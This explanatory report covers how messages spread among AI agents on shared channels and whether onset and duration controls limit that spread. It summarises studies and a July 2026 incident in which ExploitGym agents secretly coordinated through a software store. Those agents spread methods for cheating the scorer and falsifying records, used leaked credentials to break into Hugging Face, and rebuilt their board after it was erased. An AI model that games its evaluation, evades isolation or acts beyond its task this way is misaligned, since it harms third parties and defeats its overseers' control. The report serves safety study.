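# Shared communication among AI agents: how misleading information spreads and whether controls on onset and duration limit it

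## What is a shared channel, and what do onset and duration control?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or querying a database. Developers often run several agents side by side, and these agents often have a shared channel. A shared channel is any place where several agents can read what one of them writes, even if it wasn't built for messages. Examples include a group chat and a folder where every agent can save files.

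A shared channel can spread one agent's errors to the others, as well as its useful findings. Other agents may believe an error or act on it before a correction appears (a later message or check that shows the earlier one to be wrong). Designers can control at least two aspects of the timing, onset (when sharing starts) and duration (how long it lasts).

### How one agent's text reaches another

*Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of communication among agents, divides an agent into a "brain" (the language model and its memory), a perception component that turns inputs into something the model can process, and a set of actions. The model produces each output from its context, which is the text it has been given so far. At the start, the context holds instructions and the task. The model then outputs a request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries out the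 request and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches its step limit.

Another agent's words enter through the same loop. Either the receiving agent requests them with a tool, or the program inserts them without a request. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first route step by step. Four agents were given short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store, a simple database of named values. Each agent saw its instructions and the record of its own earlier operations, but not the other agents' steps. In one run, an agent had to multiply two numbers, C_A and C_B, but had the data only for C_B, which it calculated as 34. It saved that value, listed the entries in the store, and found one called C_A that it had not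 written. It read the entry, which added the value 39 to its context, and then submitted the correct product, 1,326. The store recorded no author for the entry, so nothing in the text showed where the 39 had come from.

When an agent reads an entry, a copy goes into its context and stays there even if someone later deletes the entry, until the program trims or summarises that context. This matters more because agents may have little else to distinguish them. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the developer of the Claude models, agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model. Five copies of one model in the same software therefore differ only in context, and a post that all five read makes them more alike.

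### Chats, boards, files and memories

In a group chat, the software delivers each message to every member, and it enters their contexts whether or not they asked for it. Delivery usually waits for a pause. In Avalon-M1, a system in which agents work in organisations, a private message never interrupts an agent mid-step and arrives by the next turn (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also delivers messages automatically. Each agent in a team has its own context and mailbox file, and according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, to reach everyone an agent must send one message per recipient.

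On a message board, each agent chooses when to read, so a post may be read later or not at all. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model one shared board, plus a private workspace for each, and asked them to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of test measurements. Posts stayed up for the whole run, labeled with their author and time, but an agent saw them only if it called the reading tool. In some runs, agents posted final summaries that no other agent opened.

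Shared files resemble a board with no built-in rules. Any agent with access can add files and often overwrite existing ones, so a post may change or vanish without notice. Some developers add rules by convention. In *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a workspace for teams of Claude Code agents, each message is a file that lists its sender, recipient and status. The status changes from open to resolved, and the sender later archives the file.

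Shared memory is a store that agents query. In the arithmetic experiment, agents asked for entries by name. Other systems search by similarity, which *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes as comparing a query with the stored entries and returning the closest matches. An agent using such a system sees only part of the store, which may not include the newest entries. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a method for managing old memories, points out that an entry can closely match a query, and so be returned, after it has stopped being true.

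Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, distinguishes a message bus, where a router passes each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic, from shared state, a lasting store that all agents read and write directly. According to the guide, production systems often mix patterns. *Avalon-M1* has private messages and a shared document archive, but it goes further than most systems by also letting every agent in an organisation search the full contexts of the others, past and present, including text they never posted.

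Models can also pass each other internal numerical states without first turning them into words, a method that *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls latent communication. People cannot read those states.

### Four kinds of misleading content

Misleading content is a message that moves its readers towards a false belief or an unsafe act, whether or not its author meant it to. Often the author has made an honest mistake, such as miscounting or misreading a file. Sometimes a message misleads even though every calculation is correct. In the arithmetic run described above, two other agents each worked out the eighth term of a different number sequence and saved the result under the name "eighth_term". The second agent's value, 77, replaced the first agent's, 52. When the first agent looked up its entry, it found 77, the correct answer for the other agent's sequence. It noticed the problem and submitted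 52.

Outdated information was true when its author wrote it, so a check at that moment would have passed it. It can be hard to catch later, because a report of the event that made it outdated may not mention it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, about a broken leg. The second message does not contradict the first, yet a cycling plan is now bad advice. The best model tested, in a group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2% accuracy across 400 such scenarios. Newer models may do better, and the test involved only one assistant and one user. On a shared channel, the later event may be recorded in a different agent's context, which would presumably make the conflict harder to notice.

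Anthropic built a test of deliberate falsehoods. An agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict honest reports and give the agent a way to find the liar.

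Advice to act without a required check can also mislead, even if it contains no false statement. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) studied agents that received a recommendation from a colleague before handling tasks such as payments or changes to account access. The receiving agent could check a prerequisite, such as an approval, and then act, act directly, or do nothing. Following a recommendation to act directly leads to a violation only if the approval is missing. A correction helps here only if it arrives before the agent acts.

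### Onset and duration

Onset is the point in a task at which agents may first read or write on the channel. Experimenters often count it in rounds. In each round, every agent reads what is available and then writes or acts. Many working systems have no rounds. In the function-prediction experiment, for example, each agent worked at its own pace for up to 160 steps. Without rounds, onset has to be a clock time, a number of steps or an event, such as every agent having submitted a first answer. Using an event like this has the advantage of tying onset to what the reading agent has already done. Zhu timed single messages in a similar way. In one condition, the recommendation arrived only after the agent had committed to its action.

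Onset sets the earliest time at which agents can communicate, but they may start much later. Eichhorn and colleagues kept their board open from the first step. In one run, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first shared results after taking seven of their eight measurements per function. Agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, given the same tasks, began to coordinate before taking most of theirs.

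Duration can refer to how long the channel stays open, in time or in rounds, or to message lifetime, which is how long a single post stays readable before it expires or someone removes it. Anthropic's guide lists several ways to end work on a shared store: a time limit, a rule that stops the work after a set number of cycles without new findings, or a designated agent that decides when the store contains a good enough answer. A channel can stay open for weeks while each post lasts an hour, or close to new posts while the old ones remain in an archive. A single product can also apply different lifetimes to different material. When a Claude Code session ends, the software deletes the team's directory, which holds the mailboxes, but keeps the task list so that a resumed session can find its tasks.

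Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, built a system with an unusually explicit message lifetime. Three agents exchanged messages and shared a text store, and after every cycle the software scrambled some of the letters and digits in older entries. The probability of scrambling rose with an entry's age *a*, in cycles, along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 10 and a slope of 0.5:

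p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

Once this probability reached 0.95, at an age of about 16 cycles, the software deleted the entry. The agents kept no context from one cycle to the next, so their only memory was the store and their inboxes. But some names the agents had invented stayed in use for almost all of a 100-cycle run, because the agents kept reading old entries, summarising them and saving the summaries as new entries with an age of zero. A limit on message lifetime therefore deletes the original post, but its content can remain in later ones. The study included no run without decay, so it cannot show whether decay prompted the rewriting.

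Neither onset nor duration determines how often agents write. With the same board open for the whole run, Eichhorn and colleagues counted no messages from GPT-6 Luna and about 35 per run from GPT-6 Astra. Which agents are connected to each other is also a separate choice. Yan and colleagues distinguish, among other arrangements, flat groups, in which agents interact as peers, from hierarchies, in which higher-level agents direct lower-level ones. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), on the validity of experiments with societies of language models, likewise records whether all agents or only some can see a message separately from whether agents interact once or repeatedly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a related distinction between deception, which they class as a problem of unequal information, and the spread of errors through a network.

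In practice, connections and timing can be hard to separate. A message that has to pass through two intermediaries reaches its last reader late, even if the channel was open from the start. So an experiment that rearranges the connections may also change the timing.

### Five agents and one wrong post

Suppose five agents, A to E, share a board and must count the duplicate records in a large file. The correct count is 40. They work in rounds and take turns in alphabetical order, so A reads and writes first and E last. In the first round, A mistakenly answers 46, and the others give their own answers. In the third round, B recounts and, if the board allows it, posts a correction. Nobody posts anything else. Every agent keeps whatever it has read in its context, and closing the board ends both reading and writing.

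| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at once and stays open | B to E read 46 before they answer | All can read the five answers | C to E can also read B's correction | All can read the answers and the correction |
| Opens after everyone has answered | Each agent answers alone | All can read the five answers | C to E can also read B's correction | All can read the answers and the correction |
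| Opens at once, closes after one round | B to E read 46 before they answer | Nothing to read | B cannot post its correction | Nothing to read |
| Opens at once, deletes posts after two rounds | B to E read 46 before they answer | All can read the five answers | The answers are gone; C to E can read the correction | All can read the correction, without the post it corrects |

When the board opens immediately, B sees 46 before it answers, C sees 46 and B's answer, and E sees four answers without knowing how many came from a separate count. When the board opens after everyone has answered, A's 46 appears next to four numbers that the other agents produced without seeing it. Those four could still be wrong, because copies of one model might make the same counting mistake. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents based on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch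 of a project's code.

Closing the board after one round blocks all later posts, including B's correction, but the 46 stays in the contexts of B to E, who have already read it. Deletion doesn't remove the 46 from their contexts either, but it applies to each post separately, so A's answer disappears before the third round and B's correction still gets its own two rounds. If D had repeated the 46 in a new post in round two, that copy would have stayed up through round three, beside the correction. Agents with no memory between rounds, like those of Jones and Hauert, would lose the content of a deleted post unless another post repeated it.

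The board in the function-prediction experiment most closely matches the first row of the table, but it has no rounds. No study appears to have varied onset and duration together in language-model agents, so the evidence on the two controls comes from separate experiments.

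## Do agents use shared channels that nobody told them to use?

A designer who sets when communication between agents starts or how long it lasts has to know where the agents can communicate. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI spent days exchanging messages through a store the company had set up for another purpose. Researchers have since tested which models start communicating without instructions, and others have looked for similar channels in publicly available test systems.

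### The July 2026 incident

From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tests. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in. The agents worked in separate containers (closed-off computing environments), and OpenAI meant them to be isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same store. Agents could create folders there and see those created by others, so they could pass messages through folder names.

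Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk reconstructed what happened next in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a folder and used its name to ask for ideas. Impossible tasks were common; the developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

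The attack began with a search for information about how ExploitGym scores its tasks. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

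Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and did not yet know which model had produced them. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, and the next day it announced a review with outside advisers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's technical report on its investigation adds that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

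### What the agents told one another

On the first evening, agents mostly asked questions and made requests. Later, they mostly shared information and ideas. METR sorted the messages from July 7 to 13 by their wording and counted about 37,400 that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions or requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 attempts at coordination, as well as more than 5,000 files. Most of what the agents shared was about ways to cheat on the tests. The agent that had started the board also passed its research notes to a newly launched agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent went on to hand out hundreds of assignments.

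The agents' most damaging error was to believe that the scorer would go through their records and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They had concluded this from reading the ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Within an hour of the first message, an agent had suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. As METR understands it, submitting that flag would have earned a perfect score. Instead, trying to get around the supposed check took up most of the board's activity between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack. METR used software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it classified 97 of them as wanting the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it.

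The board probably did not create this error, since agents could read the same paper themselves. But it helped spread the error, because the research notes came with a message describing the scorer as strict about how an agent had obtained its flag. The error was also hard to correct. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so no agent could submit the calculated flag, see the result and report back. Some agents left scripts running to post whatever they detected during scoring, and one script revealed part of the scoring command. On July 12, agents were still testing ways to falsify their records.

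The containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, and agents also made errors when they tried to forecast the next reset. One agent announced a pattern based on very little data, and others quickly debunked it. Another agent predicted a third large wave of resets from the interval between two earlier ones and persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but no wave came at the predicted time. These are two anecdotes from tens of thousands of messages, so they cannot show how often corrections arrived in time.

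Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from 19 agents. These signatures show that two messages came from the same author, but not that either message is true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

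METR's account also has weaknesses. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. METR's interpretation of the agents' motives is much less certain than its totals for messages and participants, which are based on a nearly complete copy of the board and about 1,300 agent records.

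### An erased board and its replacement

Agents had left messages in the same software store before the July board. According to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run on May 12 could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

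Heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, removed a shared credential, restricted what agents could request and, on July 6, switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message. This ended both the channel's duration and the lifetime of every post, but OpenAI intended neither, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed. The tests resumed on July 7. By the next afternoon agents had a new board, and about five hours later an agent that was unaware of it started another, which became the main board.

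The quick return has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI notes that the internal research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier boards existed, so it may have learned to look for them. A way to leave messages may also have been easy to find. The agent that founded the main board had been testing what it could do with folders for hours before it used one for a message. Either way, after the messages were deleted, the agents still needed help and could still write where others could read.

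Messages on the new board also stayed up after the agents that wrote them stopped running. Most of the important coordinating agents stopped early on July 12, but METR found that a later set of agents discovered the board after July 13 and adopted the signing method they found there. Within a single run, an agent's posts also stayed up when a reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent memory. One agent found messages under its own name that it had no record of sending.

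### Thirteen models and an optional board

The incident does not establish how common this behaviour is, because it involved two models, many impossible tasks and agents that could run for days. Eichhorn and colleagues designed their function-prediction experiment partly in response to it. They tested 13 models from five providers, always in groups of five copies. In one condition, they told each agent in one added sentence that a shared board was available and named the tools for reading and posting. The sentence did not mention other agents or ask for cooperation. In the other condition, the agents had no board.

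Each agent had to predict eight functions. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions and each could take eight measurements per function, so by pooling their data they could have up to 40 per function. The score for a function was 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error on 4,096 new inputs. Perfect predictions score 1, and always answering zero scores about 0.5. The table gives averages over ten runs per model.

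| Model | Score without a board | Messages per run | Change in score with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.60 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.62 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
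| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.50 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.01 |

Nine of the 13 models posted, and models that scored higher alone tended to post more. Only three gained much. Argon's average rose from .629 to .943, which for a single function would be equivalent to mean squared error falling from about 0.59 to 0.06. Argon wrote fewer messages than Astra and about as many as Sol, so the number of messages does not explain the difference, but their content may. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to wait to take measurements until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and they then took measurements that complemented one another. Sol and Astra agents mostly pooled their results only after following their own plans. Fable agents mainly reported what they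 had done, usually at the end.

For five of the models, Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many of the eight functions the agents had in common (none, four or all) and how many measurements each agent could take (4, 8, 16 or 32). The four models that communicated posted more, on average, when they shared functions, though the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at certain measurement limits, for Sol. Sol's behaviour suggests that the difference arises after agents read each other's messages. With sixteen measurements, its agents wrote about the same number of posts before first reading another agent's message, whether or not they shared functions (3.6 and 3.4 per run). After reading one, they wrote another 31.8 with all functions shared and 7.7 with none. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent replied to a proposal to pool data that its values did not match,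 and then stopped posting.

The measurement budget had a less consistent effect. Terra and Fable posted more when they had few measurements, as theories of human social learning predict for people who find it hard to learn alone. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 measurements. With 4, their messages were often general requests for advice, and the agents seldom noticed that they shared functions, even though pooling would have given them 20 measurements instead of 4. With 32, some agents concluded that their own data was enough, and the gains from the board largely disappeared.

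Agents also did not always read what others posted, so message counts overstate how far content spreads. The share of Sol agents that read at least one message from another agent rose from 46% with four measurements to 80% with 16, then fell back to 46% with 32. For Fable, the share fell from 30% with four measurements to 4% with eight. With more than eight, no Fable agent read another agent's messages, so a false post would not have misled any of them.

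The experiment provides little evidence about misleading content because the agents had no reason to mislead one another. Each was scored only on its own predictions, and helping others used up none of its measurements. The measurements contained no random error, though an agent could still post a poor guess about a function. All agents in a group were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a format.

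### A note in an unannounced folder

In another test, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and its tools. Instead, all the agents could write to a shared folder that their instructions did not mention. It held one file, a note in which a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to post their data there. The agents found the folder because they were instructed, as in every condition, to explore the whole workspace.

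Astra and Sol agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight measurements per function, and they wrote more when they shared functions. Terra agents wrote fewer, and Fable agents rarely answered. Some Fable agents described the note in their reasoning as irrelevant to their assignment or possibly untrustworthy. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the note and none replied.

When the researchers provided the same kind of folder without the note, no agent wrote a message in it. So the agents in this experiment joined an exchange only when one already appeared to be under way. In July, agents did start an exchange themselves, but there were thousands of them instead of five. Many also had impossible tasks, and some had budgets that lasted for days, whereas Eichhorn and colleagues capped the number of steps and set every model to low reasoning effort. Among thousands of agents, one may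 still write a first message even if each is very unlikely to, and one message is enough to start an exchange if others respond as Sol and Astra did.

### Separate sessions that can reach one another

OpenAI's software store was one company's internal system. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined whether similar openings exist in tools that anyone can download. They argue more broadly that unsafe behaviour can spread between agents like an infection, which requires some path between them. They audited 14 setups for testing agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories and covering tasks such as writing code, browsing the web and operating phones. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five small tests. Several setups use Docker, a program that runs software in containers.

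| System | What separate sessions share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | A default network | Test data passed from one container to the other |
| Harbor with Docker | No network, since each project has its own | A direct attempt to connect failed |
| Inspect with generated Docker settings | No network | The source code turns networking off |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | Web applications and user accounts | Possible route, though scheduling limits which tasks overlap |
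| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | A workspace reused for attempts at the same task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | No data, since each trial loads a fresh copy | Two loads gave independent data |

Separate containers don't guarantee isolation. Both systems in the first two rows put each session in its own container, but the default network settings let data through in only one of them. In the web applications, anything one session saves under a shared account could be visible to a later session, so two agents could be connected without running at the same time. Isolation also can't be inferred from the name of a test, because different groups run the same test on different infrastructure.

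The audit shows that agents could communicate this way, but Wu and colleagues do not estimate how often they do. The mini-SWE-agent test involved no language model, and the researchers gave the receiving side the sender's address. In actual use, one agent would have to find the route and another would have to read what the first left there. Wu and colleagues cite a second case in which this happened, on a public wiki. A reconstruction of the page histories found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems.

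### What a timing rule leaves open

In the example of five agents counting duplicate records, opening the board after everyone has answered protects B to E from A's 46 only if A cannot save that number somewhere else they can read. If all five can write to a common folder, sharing begins when one saves something there and another reads it. In July, sharing had no single starting point. Agents launched on July 10 and 11 found a board that already held thousands of messages, and those that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly.

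Controls on duration have the same limit. OpenAI could erase one board without preventing the next, and METR found that the July agents also passed messages through other parts of the software store and shared files through outside services. Closing the main board after a day would have shortened only one of several channels.

Onset and duration settings therefore govern only the channels a designer knows about. Before relying on either setting, a designer has to find out where several agents can both write and read, including places meant for software, test results or user accounts. It is also unknown whether opening an official channel late, or only briefly, would make agents more likely to look for another one. Eichhorn and colleagues say future experiments should vary access to communication to see when agents seek out new routes themselves.

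## When does a shared channel help, and when does it do harm?

In July, the same board gave agents working credentials but also misled them about how OpenAI would score them. Before choosing when a channel opens and closes, a designer needs to know whether its messages do more good than harm. In an experiment from autumn 2026, Zhu found that agents broke rules about four times as often after a colleague's recommendation as after a neutral message. In another experiment that autumn, reported in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that five agents sharing notes solved as many puzzle games as 33 agents working alone. The two results are compatible because the messages differed in content, in what their readers already knew and in whether readers could check them.

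### Why comparing a team with one agent is not enough

Comparing a team with a single agent on the same task does not isolate the effect of a shared channel. A team also makes more attempts, uses more computing power and usually divides up the work, and any of these can change the result even if no agent reads a message.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) used results from nine published studies to examine how much of the reported benefit of teams remains under a fairer comparison. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of these, the team did no better than separate answers combined without communication, for example by majority vote. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be due to chance. In data from Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five debating agents reached 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five answers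 the agents gave before debating reached 74.7%, so on average the debate made the group worse. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts don't show how often teams fail in general.

Comparisons of safety have the same problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible. With Claude Mythos Preview, software built by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The programmers had only their assignments and a common folder and could not message one another, so conversation among them cannot explain the gap. The researchers attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility,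 meaning that agents checked the whole system less often and left problems outside their own part to others. Adding a group chat narrowed the gap for two of the five models but did not close it. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager share a written safety specification with everyone and to give one programmer the authority to fix any safety problem.

A comparison can also make a team look more effective than it is. In an Anthropic test, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. But the forum group used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and could search anywhere, whereas each separate agent had an assigned location. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

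### Changing one message and nothing else

Zhu's protocol, SwarmSafe-Delta, avoids these problems by changing only one message. In the four-agent version, two specialists and a coordinator work on a task once, and the software saves the coordinator's recommendation. The executor, the agent that has to act, then faces the task under three conditions, receiving either the recommendation, a placebo (neutral text in the same format) or nothing. The model, tools, permissions and list of possible actions stay the same.

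The executor chooses to check first, act directly or do nothing, and the software carries out that choice in two versions of the task. The versions differ in one fact, such as whether someone has approved a payment. Fixed rules, not a language model, score the outcome.

Zhu ran 48 such tasks five times on each of four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super), which gave 960 matched sets. The effect of the message's content is the average difference within a set:

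effect = (1/960) × Σ (V_real − V_placebo)

V is 1 if the executor breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. If the no-message result is used instead of the placebo result, the estimate also includes the effect of receiving any message at all.

In these 48 tasks, the executor could check the prerequisite without help. Zhu added 12 tasks in which it needed the message to know where to look.

| Tasks | Outcome | Real message | Placebo | No message |
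|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor can check alone | Breaks a rule when approval is missing | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Executor can check alone | Succeeds when approval exists | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Executor needs the message | Completes the task safely when approval is missing | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |

In the first group of tasks, the real message raised the violation rate by 16.4 percentage points over the placebo and by 20.3 points over no message. With only a planner and an executor, the rate rose more, from 0.9% without a message to 31.7% with one. But when the action was allowed, the executor also succeeded far more often with the message. Its low violation rate without a message was partly due to inaction, which also left tasks unfinished.

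When the executor needed the message, delivering it raised safe completion by 74.2 points and cut violations from 10.0% to zero. A message naming the wrong place to look was worse than no message, and the executor completed the task safely in only one of 240 attempts. Zhu designed the tasks so that the executor would need the message, so the result shows how much a needed message can help, not how often agents need one.

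Almost all the harm came from advice to act directly. In a follow-up with 959 saved recommendations, 713 were to check first and 219 were to act directly. No executor broke a rule after advice to check first, compared with 39 when neutral text replaced the same 713 messages. After advice to act directly, 218 of 219 executors broke a rule, compared with 21 under neutral text. Coordinators based on Claude Sonnet 5 never advised acting directly. Their messages left violations unchanged and raised safe completion by 41.3 points. Because each model received its own messages, the experiment cannot show whether Sonnet 5 would have resisted bad advice.

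### Hiding, delaying and qualifying the message

The follow-up also tested ways to limit the harm. With the original recommendation, executors broke a rule in 22.7% of cases. Neutral text lowered this to 6.3%, and masking the recommendation lowered it to 4.2%. Changing only the sender's label made almost no difference (22.2%).

When the recommendation arrived after the executor had committed to its action, the rate was 1.7%. Some variation is random, since repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen action in 14 of 192 cases. The executor had only one action, so a late message was equivalent to no message. In a longer task, an agent could still read a late message before its next action, but the experiment didn't test this. Delay would also withhold useful messages, such as one telling the executor where to check, until after it had acted.

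Two safeguards left the message in place and changed the executor's instructions. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence without authority reduced violations by 9.4 points but also reduced success on allowed actions by 17.7 points. Telling it to check prerequisites before choosing reduced each by 8.9 points. The drop in success was avoidable, because an executor could complete the task in both versions by checking first. The instructions must have made some executors do nothing when they could have checked.

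These percentages do not estimate how often agents break rules in real work. The tasks were synthetic, with one action and no feedback, and no human reviewers assessed how realistic they were. Zhu also designed the timing and safeguard arms after seeing earlier results, so the findings from those arms are exploratory.

### Five agents that matched 33

Park and colleagues studied tasks in which agents could act many times and see the results. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Their agents were based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rarely finish a game alone. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on these games, so using a weaker model leaves more room to measure an improvement.

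Agents in a team had no assigned roles, and each played its own copy of the game. They shared a log of findings, a record of evidence against ideas and a list of scores. The channel was open from the start, but the prompt told each agent to claim a distinct approach before searching and to keep it unless it was blocked, another had produced a clearly better measured result or the run was ending.

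To estimate what separate agents would achieve, the researchers ran a single agent 64 times on each of 25 games. If *s* of those runs solved a game, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs solved it is

1 − C(64 − s, k) / C(64, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The table averages the results over all 25 games.

| Number of agents | Solved by separate agents | Solved by a communicating team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
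|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The five-agent teams succeeded on only four of the 25 games. On one of these, LP85, agents working alone failed in all 64 runs, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. Teams reached a higher average level than the best of five separate agents on 18 games and a lower one on the other seven. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as five separate agents, but 33 separate agents would have needed 4.9 times as many as the team.

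Unlike Zhu's comparison, this one varied more than the messages. In the game experiments, a team member that got ahead had to pause until the others caught up, and it could read notes and run commands while it waited. Separate agents had no such pauses. The team prompt also contained advice that might help an agent working alone, such as changing its approach after three attempts without improvement. There was no placebo log, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from what the agents told one another.

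### Why a verifier matters

Park and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call verified progress sharing, in which one agent makes progress that the others can confirm, and all of them can continue from there. They can confirm it with a verifier, a test outside the agents' own judgment that shows whether a result is right or better than the last. In the games, the verifier is the signal that an agent has cleared a level.

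Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while B would need four and two. Each takes six hours alone. If A shares its solution to the first stage after one hour and B then completes the second in two, they finish in three. In general, if agent *i* needs time X_ij for stage *j*, the completion times are

T_separate = min over i of (Σ_j X_ij)

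T_team = Σ_j (min over i of X_ij)

In this model, sharing can never slow the team down, because the fastest agent sets the team's time at every stage. With a single stage, sharing has no advantage. If search times are random with the same constant rate λ, a team of *k* agents finishes *m* stages in an average time of m/(kλ). If the agents copy one another so much that they form only *g* independent groups, the average rises to m/(gλ). The model assumes that transferring progress takes no time or effort and that agents never adopt a false result. It therefore shows why a reliable verifier would help, but it cannot predict what happens on a channel without one.

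The researchers also traced this kind of progress in a task where agents wrote programs to pack irregular tiles into the smallest rectangle. A scorer graded each program from 0 to 1. The best of 20 three-agent teams reached 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing tiles where they touched as many others as possible, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for about half an hour. A second agent read the message, rebuilt the method without looking at the code and made it fast enough to work. A third improved it by also counting contact with the walls. A channel that accepted only posts with a clearly better score might have blocked the original idea.

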